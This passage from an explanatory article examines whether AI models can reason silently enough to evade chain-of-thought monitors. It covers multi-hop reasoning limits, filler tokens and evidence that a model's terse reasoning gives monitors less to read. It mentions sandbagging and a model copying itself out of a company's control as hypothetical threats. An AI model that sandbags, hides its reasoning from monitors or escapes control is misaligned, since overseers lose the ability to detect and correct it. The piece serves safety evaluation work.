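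In one multiplication test with an open model, filler still helped when the researchers prevented it from attending to the question, so filler doesn't always work by letting the model do more computation on the question. Baherwani and colleagues don't claim that filler would let a model evade a monitor in a realistic case.

#### Limits on chaining from the prompt

The best reply to the worry about agents is that long silent reasoning is hard even when the facts are in the prompt. In the tests by Detkov and colleagues, accuracy with the facts in the prompt also fell steeply as chains grew longer, and models did badly even at two steps through a random network. A plan that requires ten dependent conclusions is much harder to work out silently than the fact that a report could be faked. The person who tested Astra guesses that simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) takes at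 most about three hops, while a model would need a great many to copy itself out of a company's control.

How reassuring this is depends on whether the decline persists in newer models. Astra's perfect score at up to ten hops suggests that it may not, at least on some simple tasks. An agent can also take an action, read the result in its prompt and continue from there, so a long plan can consist of short silent steps. Some of the intermediate results then appear in its actions, where a monitor can also read them.

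OpenAI's tests suggest that stronger silent reasoning already makes CoT less useful to monitors. When nobody asked the models to hide anything, the CoT alone generally gave a monitor less information about Astra's behaviour than about Sol's. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter and less informative reasoning, and says that Astra seems to have less need to write out its reasoning. The difference mostly disappeared when Astra wrote more, though not on every test. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol.

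These tests didn't vary whether the facts were in the prompt or in the weights, so they can't show whether Astra writes less because it retrieves more facts, combines them better or has learned to be brief. The UK institute concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it didn't test whether Astra can do so and made no claim about its overall monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

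Balesni and colleagues recommend testing oversight directly instead of inferring how well it works from two-hop questions. An agent would attempt a harmful task in a realistic setting, either while another model monitors its CoT or with no CoT at all. The test would include whatever mix of facts from the prompt and from memory the task involves. But if the agent failed, the result wouldn't show whether it lacked a fact, couldn't retrieve it or couldn't combine it with the others. It therefore wouldn't show which improvement would let the next model succeed.
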